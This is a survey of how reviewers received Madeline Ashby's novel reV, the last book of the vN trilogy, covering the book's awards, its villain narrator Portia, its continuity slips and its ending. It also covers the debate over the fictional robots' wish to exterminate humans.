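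The novel appears to have received no awards or nominations. Its entry at Worlds Without End lists none, though this is weak evidence because such databases miss things. The description of *reV* on Ashby's website includes the phrase "Locus and Kitschies-nominated", but this refers to Ashby, not the book. By contrast, *Company Town*, the novel she took to Tor, was nominated for the Aurora, a Canadian science fiction award, and earned a place in Canada Reads, the CBC's annual book debate.

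Scholars too seem not to have discussed the completed trilogy. A 2018 post on the blog Robotics Through Science Fiction discussed the vN and consent, including whether a robot has a real choice about sex if refusing would distress the human, and how having to obey differs from feeling an urge to. *reV* is directly relevant to both questions because the freed vN can finally refuse, but it came out two years after the post. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper on using science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, includes *vN* in a list of more than 700 works but does not discuss it there. Glenn (2022), in *HADRON AGE SF (47)*, picked *vN*, the first book, for a list of the 75 best science fiction adventures of 2004 to 2023, although *reV* also falls within those years.

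The evidence about *reV* is mostly a small number of amateur reviews, many by people who got the book free. Two of the six reviews on NetGalley are copies of blog posts, so they shouldn't count twice. Not everyone who got a free copy praised the book. crofteereader, a StoryGraph reviewer, thanked Angry Robot for the whole series but gave this volume two stars out of five. The bigger bias is probably that people who dislike a first volume rarely ask for the third. That bias probably also affects the ratings on one large readers' site, where 134 people had given *reV* an average of about 3.7 out of five, and six of them gave it one or two stars. These figures suggest that most people who finished the series liked the ending well enough, but they are very weak evidence of what other readers would think.

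### The opening chapter and Portia's voice

Almost everyone who comments on the Hammerburg chapter admires it. kalafudra called it an awesome beginning, garik16 thought the massacre "something to behold", and the Spanish-language reviewer on NetGalley found it frankly spectacular. Library Journal described it as a satirical mixture of horror, romance and science fiction.

Some of the praise for the opening came with criticism of what follows. The Spanish-language reviewer said the rest of the novel is not at the same level. kalafudra probably liked the parts outside Portia's point of view best, naming Hammerburg and the flashback to Javier's past. The opening has new characters and a self-contained story that ends in a catastrophe, after which Portia takes over.

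Portia's narration divided reviewers more than anything else in the book. garik16 admitted that her near-omniscience is a bit of a cheat, but he thought Ashby justified it, since Portia's moods colour whatever she reports. He also found her murderous asides funny, despite the serious events.

The Spanish-language reviewer objected to the same asides. Somebody dies in nearly every conversation Portia has, and the reviewer thought the device would have been stronger if Ashby had used it less. crofteereader went further, calling the villain narrator the book's biggest handicap and saying that the random killing, though consistent with Portia's character, "got old very quickly". Another reader, who had greatly enjoyed the first two novels, did not want to spend a whole book inside a mind like Portia's.

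These reviewers describe the same device similarly, so they disagree partly about how often a joke can be repeated. They also disagree about whether Portia changes. garik16 says she grows in ways he did not expect, while crofteereader calls her the most stereotypical villain ever. Both can be right, because the growth readers report is in how she deals with other vN, especially Amy, while her contempt for humans doesn't change. One reader had hoped she would learn better and decided, a little sadly, that this was not the point of the book. Readers waiting for Portia to start caring about her victims will find her static, and the repeated killings will seem like padding.

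### Loose pieces

kalafudra called the novel "a bit patchworky". Its fragments and flashbacks should have formed a kaleidoscope, she wrote, but felt scattered. She had also noticed abrupt transitions in the first two books, above all in action scenes, so the fault is not entirely due to the new narrator. She still found the novel engrossing and rated it "really good". crofteereader suspected that somebody within the story had assembled it from pieces of data, which would explain the jumps, but thought Ashby had not developed the idea enough. One long flashback, in crofteereader's view, exists for the sake of a single small moment that the plot then hurries past.

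crofteereader also accused Ashby of contradicting *iD*. According to this review, *reV* repeats a whole radio show from the second novel word for word but sets it months later in a different context, and kills a character who was already dead. Another reader insists that the third book reinterprets earlier events without altering any. crofteereader's charge deserves more weight, because it names particular scenes that anyone with both books could check. After such a long gap and a change of editor, slips of this kind would not be surprising. She may also have reused the broadcast on purpose, since Portia is hardly a neutral witness, but a resurrected minor character is harder to explain that way.

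Reviewers also disagreed about the pace. garik16 was impressed that Ashby creates any tension when Amy and Portia seem nearly omnipotent. Several readers thought the final confrontation came too suddenly, and one complained that the characters do little until they discover where the threat is, then immediately go to face it.

### Whether Amy's plan convinces

The Spanish-language reviewer on NetGalley judged the Mars plan most harshly, finding it very naive and technically unexplained. The reviewer thought this was a pity, because the plan and some late revelations could have been the starting point for further novels. Overall, the reviewer found the book a functional but somewhat disappointing end to the trilogy.

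Salon Futura's reviewer also had a few reservations about Ashby's solution, but didn't list them, and praised a "wonderful spanner" that she throws into the works. The reviewer defended the series as valuable mainly for its questions, and thought it foolish to expect a solution to relations between humans and vN when there is none for relations among humans. In the reviewer's view, readers should come away thinking about how they treat other species and one another.

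That is a reasonable defence of the trilogy, but a weaker one of *reV*. Portia's excuse for acting is that Amy's escape may come too late. Readers can't judge whether she had to act without some idea of how the escape works and how long it will take, so the missing engineering matters even to those who don't care about rockets. The reviewer kalafudra, who liked the book, could not tell how the family had left Earth.

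Another NetGalley member had no such trouble and gave Amy most of the credit for the book's ideas. This reviewer took the "revelation" in the title to be Amy's, because she discovers what her species could become and then rewrites it. The reviewer was interested in how Amy changes the vN, while the Spanish-language reviewer wanted to know how she would get them off the planet. Ashby seems to have put much more work into how Amy changes them.

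### Whether Portia is right

Salon Futura's reviewer found it hard not to think Portia was right. Kara.Reviews' *Review of vN*, about the first novel, was also partly sympathetic, calling her methods reprehensible but allowing that her cause might be just. It questioned, though, whether vN were ready for freedom at all, since Javier cared so little about his own damaged son.

The trilogy justifies Portia's fear of humans much better than her remedy, which is to exterminate them. Amy's human father, Jack, is the best counterexample. He kept his daughter hungry for years, but he did nothing close to deserving death, and an argument for exterminating humanity has to justify killing people like him.

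One reader made roughly this objection, writing that the people who built the vN may be mostly evil but that this does not make everyone evil, and that Ashby asks a lot when she passes over human extinction so quickly. The same reader still thought the book felt like a happy ending, and came away uneasy about being human. This is some evidence for Salon Futura's remark as a description of the novel's effect on readers, who can reject Portia's argument and still end up on her side.

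### The anger and the epilogue

garik16 found far more "righteous fury" in *reV* than he remembered from the other two novels. He thought it worked as an answer to persecution, and wondered whether it had entered the book during the years of delay. That is a guess, and Ashby has not said so. Library Journal saw a gentler book, about "ethics, compassion, and the possibility of starting over" after generations of abuse. Amy's story supports that description and Portia's supports garik16's. A reader's view of the tone probably depends on which of them seems to have won.

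The fury depends on the reader remembering what humans did to the vN, and Ashby includes many reminders. The Spanish-language reviewer thought there were too many, since the earlier volumes had already described so much of the sexual abuse. garik16, who posted a content warning, thought *reV* milder than its predecessors. He reported no explicit rape and said that the main characters, for once, are largely free of problems of consent, though some minor characters suffer abuse in short scenes. At least one reader thought no purpose could excuse the material. Many vN have adult bodies but are only a few years old, and this reader regarded humans' sexual use of them as paedophilia and wished to forget the trilogy.

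A weakness in the case for the novel's anger is that the anger falls mostly on people the reader never meets. If the ending is an answer to persecution, it gives little attention to the people who are killed, just as persecutors give little attention to their victims.

The reviewer garik16 liked the epilogue least, in which a character returns without explanation. The NetGalley member who admired Amy's discoveries praised the trilogy through to "the final epilogue" and thought the ending fitting. Another reader complained that a death just before the end was a somewhat easy way to raise the stakes. If the character who dies is the one who returns, the two objections reinforce each other, because the return undoes the loss. Amy's earlier return is a precedent, but Javier had to work for it, and garik16 saw no reason for this one.

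### Reading it without the first two

garik16 had forgotten most of the earlier novels and prepared by skimming a few chapters of *iD*. He concluded that the barest refresher is enough, and that even going in with old memories would probably do. Another reader, who had last opened the series eight years before, thought *reV* worked as a standalone.

The review on the blog Looking For a Good Book (2021) is a better test, because the reviewer read *reV* without knowing that it belonged to a series. He found the writing crisp and the characters unusual enough to overcome his initial dismay at another story about a robot growing up. But he felt throughout that he was missing something, and learned that there were earlier books only when he looked for a cover image for his post. He gave the novel 3.5 out of five and did not plan to read the others. His experience suggests that a newcomer can follow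 and enjoy the plot but will have much less reason to care about it. This is unsurprising, since the narrator is a grandmother whose worst acts and history with Amy are in the earlier volumes.

He added that the publisher should reissue the first two books if it wanted new readers. Angry Robot had already done so in its omnibus, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed. The omnibus had nine ratings and no reviews on one readers' site.
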